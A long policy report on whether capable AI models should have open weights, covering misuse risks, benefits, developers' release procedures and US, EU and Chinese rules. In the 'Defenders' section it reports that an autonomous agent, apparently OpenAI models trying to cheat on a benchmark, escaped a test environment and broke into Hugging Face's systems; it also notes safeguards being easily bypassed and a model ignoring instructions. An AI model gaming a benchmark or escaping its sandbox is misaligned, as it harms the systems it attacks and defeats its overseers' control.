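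Criminals have used AI tools of every kind for hacking, and open models make these tools cheaper. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as the closed models it rivalled. An attacker still has to get into a network where people may be watching. A company can fix a program on its own servers in an afternoon, but a flaw in a hospital's old scanner may go unfixed for a decade because the manufacturer no longer updates it. The worst case would probably involve many organisations that have the same flaw and are slow to fix it.

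AISI estimates that open models reach each level of ability four to seven months after closed ones, so openness matters for a limited time. Defenders can use this delay. Fasano and colleagues report that the trusted organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. After an open release, small defenders can run the same searches on their own code, but victims of sexual deepfakes gain no real equivalent.

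Lawfare, a publication on security law, argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. It says governments can't keep such models from criminals, so they should put more effort into securing computer systems. This advice is sensible whatever one thinks of open release. But delaying criminals' access would still help, because each extra month gives more time to secure thousands of systems.

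In politics, recorded misuse is common, but most of it, like CopyCop's articles, reaches few people. The worst case is a fabrication released so close to an election that people vote before fact-checkers can expose it, which they can usually do within a day or two.

**Health care.** Billing checks work against fraud whether or not models are open, so the main risk from openness is tampered medical models. In the worst case, which remains hypothetical, many hospitals would download the same corrupted copy and take months to notice.

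**Biotechnology.** There is no publicly known attack in which someone used a generative model to help spread a disease. Attackers face greater obstacles here than in any of the other fields, but the possible harm is also far larger and the response slower. Even the first Covid-19 vaccine, developed in record time, took about eleven months to get from the virus's genome to authorisation. Researchers will not know how much openness matters until they run large trials with adapted open models.

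### Frequency and severity

Sexual deepfakes have harmed by far the most people so far, but misuse in biotechnology could plausibly cause the largest single disaster. Hacking ranks high on both measures, which may be why it has dominated the argument over open weights in 2026.

A single rule for all open-weight models would be too strict for some and too weak for others, because these risks come from different kinds of models. Restricting open language models with virology knowledge would not protect a woman whose former partner uses an image model on his own computer to make sexual deepfakes of her. Removing sexual material from the image model's training data might help her, but it would not reduce the biological risk.

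Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* suggests another way to divide the risks, by whether society can safely wait and react. It argues that criminal hacking does not need to be stopped in advance. Hundreds of people are hacked every day, and a rise might cost billions of dollars, but companies and governments would see the damage and respond. Society has to act beforehand on a danger that gives no warning before a catastrophe.

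This test is useful, but hacking does not pass it so easily. A series of thefts gives defenders time to learn, but a simultaneous attack on many hospitals might not. An engineered epidemic fails the test more clearly, because the first one could be catastrophic. Sexual deepfakes pass in the narrow sense that society will survive them. But society has already been waiting for several years, and each victim suffers the full harm however well the law responds later.

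Frequent harms are also easier for governments to learn from. If a new rule cuts reports of sexual deepfakes by a third, the drop will appear in the figures within a year. But the record will look the same with or without a rule on biological models that halves a very small chance of an epidemic. Policy on rare disasters therefore has to rely more on tests, trials and expert judgement, which people can dispute for much longer.

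### Would terrorists use these models?

The severe cases in biology, and some of those in hacking, require someone who wants to cause mass harm, most obviously a terrorist. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee et al., 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a first major attack. A pre-mortem assumes that something has gone wrong and works backwards to the likely causes. The paper covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks, sketches two hypothetical scenarios and ends with nine predictions about how the first attack may happen.

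The predictions are meant to be falsifiable, which is welcome because many warnings in this field are vague. But predictions about how an attack would happen can be tested only if an attack occurs, and they may all be correct even if the chance of one is tiny. They are most useful for finding weak points that would be worth fixing anyway, such as a hosting site that carries altered models.

Sceptics reply that terrorists have seldom wanted advanced weapons and tend to choose what is cheap, reliable and easy to obtain, which in recent years has often meant knives and vehicles. Al-Qaeda spent heavily on chemical and biological programmes in the 1990s and early 2000s without showing that it could use them effectively in an operation. No one has confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, despite decades of warnings. Terrorists are quick to adopt new ways of communicating,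 so the sceptics expect them to use AI mainly for translation and propaganda. Focusing on imagined attacks also takes money and attention away from preventing ordinary ones.

The historical pattern has exceptions. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, had money, trained scientists and years to prepare. It tried and failed to use biological weapons, then released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a model could make up for the skills such a group lacked.

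The sceptics' argument concerns the weapon more than the source of advice. A downloaded chatbot is cheap and easy to obtain, which are qualities terrorists are thought to prefer, but a biological weapon remains difficult and unreliable even when the advice is free. The sceptics' case would weaken considerably if trials showed that beginners with an adapted open model could reliably complete the laboratory work. It is also weaker for hacking, because criminals and hostile states already attack for money or intelligence and have good reason to try a better tool.

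## What would be lost if capable models stayed closed?

If developers stopped publishing capable models, people would keep the ones they had already downloaded, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, but they would lose future models. That loss would grow as the old models aged. It would also vary by user. A scientist may need the weights themselves, while a small business may only want a cheap model that its supplier can't take away.

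### Researchers

A researcher who uses a closed model can usually do little more than send it prompts and study the answers. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) identifies about 250 papers, published between 2019 and 2024, that used models from eight open families in ways that required access to the weights.

Miller and colleagues sorted the research methods into eight types. Five were impossible without weights, including compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware and combining two models into one. Another two, fine-tuning and examining a model's internal workings, mostly required weights. Only prompting did not require them, and researchers used almost nothing else in a comparison group of 137 papers on closed models. Because Miller and colleagues searched for papers about open models, their sample can't show what share of all AI research depends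 on weights.

The study of models' internal workings matters most for safety. Gemma Scope, for example, is a public set of tools that breaks down the activity inside Google's Gemma 2 models into simpler patterns that people can try to interpret. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, expect such work to benefit safety research significantly in the long run. Open weights also let the FAR.AI team measure how much dangerous capability the refusals in Llama and Qwen were masking.

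Weights help with replication too. When a company retires an old version of a closed model, nobody can repeat the experiments that used it.

### Defenders

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems and spread through them over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the log with leading hosted models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

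The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. Running it locally also kept the attacker's data, including the passwords and keys in it, inside the company.

OpenAI later said that its models, including one it had not yet released, had carried out the break-in. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that they had escaped from a test environment while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Keeping those models' weights private did not prevent the break-in, and a model with public weights helped the victim understand it.

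This is the best case yet for open weights in defence, but it supports a narrower conclusion than some people have drawn. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted ones. Anthropic could have avoided the refusals by giving pre-approved security teams a version with fewer filters. But the log would still have had to leave Hugging Face's servers, which some organisations can't allow. Hospitals have a similar reason to run models locally, since doing so keeps patient records on site.

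### Businesses

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates how much money open models could save. It studies OpenRouter, a service that gives businesses access to many models. On average, closed models processed 80% of the text on the service, although they cost about six times as much as open ones.

The researchers found cases where customers used a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on standard tests. They calculated what these customers would have saved by switching, then scaled this up to the whole market. Their preferred estimate of the savings for 2025 was 24.8 billion dollars, within a range of 20.1 to 48.3 billion.

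Buyers could have saved that money but didn't, so they would not have lost it if the open models had disappeared. Nagle and Yue also did the reverse calculation, moving existing users of open models to closed ones. They estimated that people were already getting between 0.35 and 1.23 billion dollars of value from open models, which is a better guide to the immediate loss. This estimate leaves out the value of fine-tuned models, which may be large.

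Both estimates are rough. OpenRouter handled less than 1% of the market, and the calculation ignores the cost of rebuilding a product around a different model. Nagle told Eastwood in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that this cost can be considerable. Nagle is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. Much of the saving would come out of closed developers' revenue, which pays for research that open developers may be building on. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if Chinese companies trained their models on the outputs of American ones, as their critics allege, they are "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp".

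The immediate loss would probably be much larger now. Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that by 2026 open models accounted for 69.1% of the classified text on OpenRouter. But OpenRouter users like to compare models and switch between them, so the wider market may have changed less.

### Governments and neglected languages

A government that depends on a foreign company's hosted model can lose access if the company raises its prices, goes bankrupt or is caught in a diplomatic dispute. It could keep using a downloaded copy whatever happened to the developer. Developers cannot recall published weights, which makes a dangerous release so serious but also protects such a government's access. Rich countries have similar worries. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* found preliminary evidence that open models could give the US Department of Defense a wider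 choice of suppliers.

Nagle expects countries with little money to turn to open models in any case. He warns that American influence in those countries may decline if all the good open models are Chinese. Keeping American models closed might therefore change whose models these countries depend on without reducing the number of open models in circulation.

Open models benefit speakers of smaller languages because other groups can adapt them when a large developer has no commercial reason to do so. AI Singapore, a national research programme, further trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on Southeast Asian languages, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao. Training a comparable model from scratch would have cost far more. Bengio and colleagues warn that without open weights, communities in poorer regions risk being left out of AI's benefits.

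### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Supporters of openness also argue that it makes AI more secure, because outsiders can find flaws that the developer missed and defenders get the same tools as attackers. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) writes, "Safety is not secrecy. Safety is error correction." François and colleagues cite the long experience with published hacking tools, quoting CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA reports that security specialists generally believe these tools help defenders more than they help attackers, many of whom would get them anyway.

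The comparison with ordinary software is imperfect, because nobody can spot a mistake by reading a model's weights. Unlike many hacking tools, a model like GLM-5.3 is too expensive for most attackers to build. Bengio and colleagues think wider scrutiny makes it more likely that someone will find a flaw, though they add that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

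On 27 July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to promote the security argument and build shared defensive tools. The alliance, now a Linux Foundation project, had more than 120 members by 4 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* proposes an exchange where organisations would confidentially report AI incidents and near misses so that others could learn from them.

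NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* asks governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It acknowledges that people can misuse open models and remove their safeguards, but argues that closed models carry risks too. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter NVIDIA published three days earlier, says more frankly that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and altered versions are hard to trace.

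Most of the alliance's members stand to gain from open models. Nvidia sells the chips the models run on, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers. Axios observes that a company's source of income helps predict its position. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied trying to protect the business and said he had "never advocated" a ban on open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Commercial interest doesn't fully explain who signed, however, because Google and OpenAI also sell mostly closed models and both signed.

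### Does the security argument work outside software?

The argument is strongest in software, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and fix it. Bengio and colleagues cite a report that Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown flaws, helped stop attackers from exploiting one in 2025. Big Sleep is Google's own tool, so the case is better evidence for using AI in defence than for releasing weights publicly. Still, an organisation with an open model can run similar searches on code it doesn't want to send to anyone else.

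**Biotechnology.** A vaccine researcher and an attacker might get equally good advice from the same model, but the researcher still needs clinical trials and factories before anyone is protected. Amodei makes this point in Anthropic's position statement on open weights, arguing that defence against an engineered virus would take years even in the best case. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that suggests attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The best defences, such as screening DNA orders, also work without giving every defender a powerful model. Nvidia's case for the alliance concerns cybersecurity and should not be extended to pathogens.

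**Politics.** A newspaper could run an open model to check a suspicious video, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are still immature. Even a correct verdict may come too late. A software company can send a fix to every customer overnight, but a newspaper's correction may never reach the people who believed the video, and some of them may distrust the newspaper.

If medical models stayed closed, outside researchers couldn't examine them for planted errors. But releasing the weights also makes such errors easier to plant.

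### Concentration of power

The other main argument for openness is that closed models give too much power to the companies that own them. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, warns that a few firms would decide who gets access to the best AI, at what price, and whose values it reflects. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, adds that without open competitors, those firms could raise prices until they captured much of the value that customers now receive. Governments might also find it easier to pressure three companies than thousands of organisations with their own copies.

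Unlike misuse, this danger can arise even when everyone obeys the law. It is also hard to measure, and open weights may do less to prevent it than their supporters hope. The US government agency NTIA noted in 2024 that Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's leading processors by the end of that year, while top universities had only hundreds. Publishing weights does not narrow that gap. Someone who can't afford to run Kimi K3 gains a useful choice of hosting companies, but not much power.

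Open models also come from a small number of companies, any of which can stop releasing them. By August 2025, Meta, long the best-known American supporter of open weights, had delayed its largest open model, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Konwinski proposes a well-funded research commons that would build leading models in public, so openness would not depend on any one company's business plan.

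### Structured access and weaker open models

The strongest reply to all these arguments is that people could keep most of the benefits without public weights for the most capable models. Developers could give vetted users deeper access to those models and publish slightly weaker ones. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each alternative would work.

| Benefit | Vetted access to a closed model | A public model some months behind |
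|---|---|---|
| Research on how models work | Good, if companies allow enough access | Good for most questions |
| Defence against hacking | Good, except where data can't leave the building | Worse as the lag grows |
| Lower prices | Poor | Good for routine work |
| Neglected languages | Fair, through hosted fine-tuning | Good |
| Independence from suppliers | Very poor | Good for routine work |
| Limits on concentrated power | Very poor | Fair |

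Most published research would lose little from a delay. The open models in the study by Miller and colleagues mostly had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and many laboratories couldn't run a much larger one. The exceptions are studies of behaviour that appears only in the most capable models, such as recognising when they are being tested.

For those questions, *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) suggests giving outside researchers the minimum access their work requires. Miller and colleagues agree that companies could in theory offer much more access than they do now. But companies have reasons not to, because deeper access could expose trade secrets and help competitors. A researcher whose findings might embarrass a company would also need that company's permission to begin. Structured access would be a much better substitute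 if an independent body decided who qualified.

Defenders have more to lose from a long delay. If open models were a year behind closed ones, defenders with vetted access to closed models would have an advantage over criminals who relied on open ones. But some attackers would have better models, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, and defenders who had to keep all data on their own machines would have only the older open models.

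Users with vetted access still depend on the company, which can withdraw that access. A slightly older public model would make them independent, at least for work such as translation or customer service, where a few months' progress seldom matters. The argument about power depends most on having public weights at the frontier. OpenAI approved gpt-oss for release partly because it was behind the best closed models, including the company's own GPT-5. AI Frontiers objects that if this became the rule, the public would always get second-best models, which it calls "digital feudalism". The term seems too strong for a four-month lag, but it would be fair if the lag grew to several years or the best closed models gave their owners a lead that nobody else could make up.

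## How do developers decide whether to release?

After testing a model, a developer must decide whether the results justify a release that it cannot undo. The company that built the model almost always makes this decision itself. Several organisations have proposed procedures for making it, and a few decisions since 2025 show how companies respond to worrying test results.

### The procedure from Concordia AI and Z.ai

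Tse and colleagues start from red lines, which are outcomes that no developer should accept, in areas such as hacking, biological weapons and mass manipulation. To judge whether a release would cross one, a developer considers four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model and who oversees them. Published weights may end up in a hospital, a bank or a private project in any country.
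- **Threat source:** who or what could cause the harm, from a criminal gang to a careless engineer.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do without added safeguards. For an open model, this means the most that a well-resourced team could get out of it through further training.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for example through secure software or the screening of DNA orders.

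The environment, the threat sources and the model's capability determine how much danger a release creates. The release becomes unacceptable when that danger exceeds what society can absorb, which depends on its resilience. The same model could therefore be safe to publish in a country whose hospitals install security fixes within days, but not in one where they take a year. Since people in any country can download the weights, the slower country presumably matters more to the decision.

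Tse and colleagues set lower thresholds for open models because publication makes the environment unpredictable and gives every kind of attacker access at once. They say the thresholds might rise if outside users prove good at finding and fixing problems, but they don't say how much lower the thresholds should be. They ask for an overall judgement instead of a pass mark on each point. An overall judgement is realistic because nobody knows how to weigh DNA screening against a test score, but two honest developers could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

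The answer puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies without refusals | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and hosting sites | Release in stages, approve users individually, or host the model while evaluating further |
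| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and reassess |

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone, because identity checks and request filters can manage these risks only while the developer hosts the model. Most of the yellow options therefore involve delaying publication of the weights. If a developer discovers after releasing a model that it belongs in the red zone, the developer can only warn people and rely on hosting sites and defenders for any further response.

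### Two proposals for tiered release

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, also proposes that the degree of openness depend on demonstrated safety. Most models would stay open. Above a set level of danger, only credentialed researchers could download the weights, much as medical scientists apply to use the genetic and health records in UK Biobank. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without receiving the weights.

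Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds and testing methods. A developer might then have to present a safety case, a structured argument that links precise claims about a model's safety to evidence. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026, explains how Thinking Machines approaches release decisions. The American company had just released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It considers whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. Defenders would get hosted access first so they could repair their systems. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and vetted researchers could study its internal workings. The public would get monitored access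 before anyone decided whether to publish the weights. At each stage, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

The two proposals differ mainly over who decides. Özcan and colleagues want outside bodies to set the standard, while Thinking Machines keeps the decision and says it will publish more detailed criteria later. The company admits it has not decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, what should halt the process or how to measure readiness. Without those answers, "the most open option the evidence supports" could describe almost any decision. The company also sells Tinker, a hosted fine-tuning service of the kind it recommends as an intermediate stage.

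Before Thinking Machines released Inkling, four outside organisations tested it, including FAR.AI, which examined hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company also trained versions that complied with harmful requests, and found that they remained comparable to existing open models. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. That conclusion depends on what other companies had already released, so the baseline can drift as they release more capable models. Thinking Machines partly recognises this problem, saying that a model can add danger without being more capable if it makes a harmful ability easier to use.

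### OpenAI and gpt-oss

In 2025, OpenAI announced plans to publish the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2. It promised to test the model against its own risk framework, then postponed the release, citing safety concerns. In worst-case tests, an adapted version of the model stayed below the company's "High" level in both biology and hacking, and OpenAI published the weights in August.

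Outside groups played some part, but OpenAI wrote the framework, set the threshold and judged the result. Shortly before the release, Özcan and colleagues wrote that the postponement might set a valuable precedent, but noted that the process was voluntary and had no external oversight.

Thinking Machines credits OpenAI's study for its own approach to testing altered models, so the precedent seems to have had some effect. Publishing the weights also led to a defensive tool, gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of open models that OpenAI fine-tuned from gpt-oss to check content against a written policy. Other developers can use these models as filters.

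### Z.ai and GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights. The company wrote that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during training. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai rewarded the model for finding flaws but did not intend its skill at exploiting them to grow so much. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from further training. The case illustrates why Tse and colleagues tell developers to test again after any material change in training, even when the underlying model is old.

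Selected security partners used GLM-5.3 in controlled environments first. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and said its models had already found more than 2,400, according to Axios. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to publicly justify delaying open weights on safety grounds. Concordia AI wrote the release framework with Z.ai, so Wagner is not a neutral source on the company, but the delay itself is documented.

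The weights appeared on 28 August. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum*, concludes that outsiders cannot tell what Z.ai achieved in the two weeks. Some of the work, such as new systems to screen requests and monitor the model, could not have outlasted the release. The time probably helped the partners more, if they used it to find and repair flaws.

An unusual condition in the GLM-5.3 licence requires any company that hosts models for others and has annual revenue above 10 billion dollars to pass a safety review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. This gives Z.ai some influence over the largest hosting companies, but none over a small host that ignores the licence or a criminal with a private copy. Hugging Face later showed about 410,000 downloads of the model in one month.

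The published government assessment came only after the model's release, as did Anthropic's finding that simple techniques usually got past the safeguards. According to AsiaOne, the security firm Irregular said in October that the model had repeatedly ignored instructions in some tests.

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing a suitable release channel. They published their framework after Z.ai had released the weights, so the example shows how Z.ai explains its decision but is not an independent test of the framework.

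### Moonshot AI and Kimi K3

Moonshot AI had more outside evidence before its release than Z.ai did. Four days before Kimi K3's weights were due, the British and American institutes reported that the model was well behind the best closed models at hacking, but that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot still released the weights, with a technical report and a custom licence, according to TechInformed.

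The assessment did not clearly count against release. Under the framework by Tse and colleagues, a model far less capable than the best closed models needs only light checks, and the institutes did not advise Moonshot to wait. But UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary, and could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. They also did not report testing a version trained further for hacking, which is the most important test for an open release.

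Moonshot also had a commercial reason to go ahead. Krywko reports that it had stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after launching K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the customers that Moonshot could not. Its later decision to remove security material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that it took the hacking risk more seriously by October, although its own tests may have prompted that change.

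### Anthropic and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic does not publish the weights of its leading models, so in April 2026 it had to decide who could use Claude Mythos Preview through its own service. The company reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, in every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. It gave access only to trusted organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

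Anthropic decided to restrict the model based on its own evidence and could have lifted the restriction at any time. CAISI later tested the model and confirmed that it was far better at building exploits than the open models of the time.

Fasano and colleagues explain that Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same ability soon and wanted to give defenders a head start. By their comparison, that head start ended four to five months later, when GLM-5.3 arrived. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, rates GLM-5.3 as equal to the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That would put it behind Mythos Preview, so the head start may have lasted longer.

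Z.ai lifted its restriction after two weeks, but Anthropic kept its own. It offered the public Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards against hacking, and gave only vetted organisations Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards. A company can keep such a restriction in place for years if it keeps the weights private.

### Meta's case-by-case approach

Meta long favoured open release on principle. In 2025 it published the weights of Llama 4, then its most advanced series. Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment of those models against Meta's safety framework, which did not commit the company to publishing one. Meta then delayed its largest open model, but returned to open release in 2026 with Muse Spark Open. It now seems to decide separately for each model whether to release it openly.

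The developer's current policy document is the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Tse and colleagues cite it as a developer's admission that methods for monitoring an open model after release are still underdeveloped.

### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that releasing a model would be worth $2 billion to society, and that the only serious risk is a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. On average, the release does more good than harm if it raises the probability of the catastrophe by less than 0.2 percentage points, or one chance in 500 ($2 billion divided by $1 trillion).

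Suppose three experts estimate the added probability at 0.02%, 0.2% and 2%. The expected harm (the probability multiplied by the cost) is then $0.2 billion, $2 billion or $20 billion. The lowest estimate strongly favours release and the highest strongly opposes it. If the catastrophe has never happened, the developer may have no evidence to determine which expert is right.

Delaying the release changes the calculation. Suppose the model would be useful for 20 months and the developer waits two months before releasing it. This loses a tenth of the benefit, or $0.2 billion, but defenders use the time to halve the added probability.

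| Added probability if published now | Net value if published now | Net value after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | +$1.8 billion | +$1.7 billion |
| 0.2% | $0 | +$0.8 billion |
| 2% | –$18 billion | –$8.2 billion |

With these numbers, immediate release is best when the added probability is below 0.04%, and delayed release is best between 0.04% and 0.36%. Above 0.36%, the developer should not publish at all. These ranges correspond roughly to the green, yellow and red zones, though Tse and colleagues do not derive their zones this way.

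Waiting helps only because of what defenders do in the meantime. If two months of preparation reduced the probability by only a twentieth, delay would not be the best choice at any starting probability. That may be close to the truth in biology, where better defences take much longer to build. In hacking, two months could be enough to fix many programs.

### Developers as their own judges

One objection to all these procedures is that the company that gains from a release also estimates its risk. Its incentives are distorted even if everyone involved is honest. In the worked example, a catastrophe would cost society 1 trillion dollars, but a company worth 50 billion could lose at most 50 billion of that. At an added probability of 2%, the company's expected loss is 1 billion dollars, while society's is 20 billion. If the company expected to earn 1.5 billion from the release, it would profit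 from publishing despite the much larger expected loss to everyone else.

Developers can argue that they know their models best and that only they can test them from the start of training. They can also invite outside testers, as Thinking Machines did. This helps, but a developer that chooses the testers, sets their deadline and decides what counts as material risk still controls most of the judgement.

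Governments could do more of the testing. A former head of AI diplomacy at the US State Department argues in Just Security that the joint assessment of Kimi K3 proves governments can examine a new model and publish the results within days. He or she also recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but that the government then held the results for months. A fast assessment is useful only if officials publish it before the weights come out. Even then, Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, was free to disregard the assessment.

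### "Rivals will publish anyway"

A developer may argue that holding back is pointless because a competitor will soon release an equally capable model, and a good deal of evidence supports this. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, which suggests that few abilities stay private for long. Özcan and colleagues report that Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 in 2025 for a possible role in weapons development, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general tests. They acknowledge that general tests do not measure the danger that concerned Anthropic, but the public had no common standard for comparing the two decisions.

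A rival's plan to release an equivalent model makes a company's decision matter less, but it does not turn a bad release into a good one. In the earlier example of a release with an added probability of 2%, if a rival will publish an equivalent model two months later, the first company is responsible only for the two extra months of danger. That is a tenth of the 20-month total, so the expected harm falls from 20 billion dollars to 2 billion. But the company also provides only two extra months of benefit, worth 0.2 billion dollars, so the harm is still ten times the benefit. The rival's plan mostly affects the company's private reasons for releasing, since being first may win customers who stay.

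The early months may also be the most dangerous, because defenders have had the least time to prepare. A company often cannot be sure that a rival is as close as it seems. When Z.ai held back GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 was already public but was much worse at building exploits, so Z.ai could wait without a competitor making the delay pointless.

The argument that others will publish anyway is partly self-fulfilling. If three companies would each prefer to wait but expect the others to publish, all three publish. A shared standard could prevent this, which is one reason Özcan and colleagues want safety institutes in different countries to coordinate their tests.

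Without such a standard, the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. If ten companies each have a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is a 65% chance that at least one will publish. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A cautious company therefore has a reason to ask why the others have held back before it trusts its own reassuring test results.

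### Can expected value handle rare catastrophes?

Many people distrust calculations like the one above when the possible harm is enormous, partly because the probability is little more than a guess. Averaging also gives a trillion-dollar disaster the same weight as 500 separate losses of 2 billion dollars, although a society can recover from those much more easily than from one disaster that destroys its hospitals and supply chains together. And the people who would suffer the disaster may not be the ones who benefit from the release.

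Red lines avoid some of these problems by ruling out certain outcomes whatever the benefit, but they still require an estimate of risk. Every capable model adds some tiny probability of disaster, so a rule against any added risk would forbid releasing any of them. Someone still has to decide how much ability, and how much chance of misuse, is too much.

A better reply is to include the option to wait and learn in the calculation. Suppose the developer considers the three estimates equally likely. Their average is 0.74%, so publishing immediately has an expected net value of minus 5.4 billion dollars. Publishing after the two-month delay, whatever happens in the meantime, still gives minus 1.9 billion. But if further tests during the delay show which estimate is right, the developer can publish in the two safer cases, gaining 1.7 or 0.8 billion, and keep the weights private in the dangerous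 one. Averaged over the three cases, that plan is worth about 0.8 billion dollars.

Real tests rarely give such a clear answer, and two months would be too short for the laboratory trials needed to assess the biological risk. Waiting is worth much less if the developer learns nothing from it or has already promised a release date.

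## What do the United States, the European Union and China require?

None of these three governments requires a developer to get permission before publishing a model's weights. The European Union comes closest to regulating the decision, because it requires the developer of a very large model to assess and reduce the model's risks even if the weights are public. The United States relies mainly on voluntary testing and state transparency laws. China combines official guidance with binding rules for companies that offer AI services to the public.

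| | What binds a developer who publishes weights | What is voluntary | Who answers for a modified copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | State transparency laws, for the largest developers | Government testing before release | No specific rule, so courts would apply general liability law |
| European Union | The AI Act, with most duties for the largest models | The Code of Practice | The modifier, but under the AI Act only after very extensive retraining |
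| China | Laws on public AI services, data and cybersecurity | The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Whoever is at fault |

### American federal policy

American officials have favoured open release under both Biden and Trump. In July 2024 the NTIA recommended that the government monitor open-weight models for evidence of risks, without restricting them, and act only if the evidence justified it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and promised support for open models, partly because they could become the standard for business and research around the world. It left developers to decide whether to release their models.

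The executive order of June 2026, which created the voluntary scheme for early government access, expressly avoided any licensing requirement. A developer that plans to publish its weights can decline to take part.

The government used export law much more forcefully that month, but against a developer of closed models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone until 1 July. If Anthropic had already published the weights, the letter would have had no effect on private copies.

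American export rules generally exclude information that is freely available to the public. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a January 2025 rule, also exempted open weights. It would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), the government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect and has not replaced it. Cheung and Wang conclude that Washington has no legal tool for controlling model weights. An American export rule would not restrict Chinese models, which Americans download from abroad.

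### State laws and liability

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release such a model and report serious incidents to the state. Letting other people copy or modify a model counts as releasing it, so open weights are not exempt. The state can't use the law to block a release.

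New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The version legislators first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version omits this ban.

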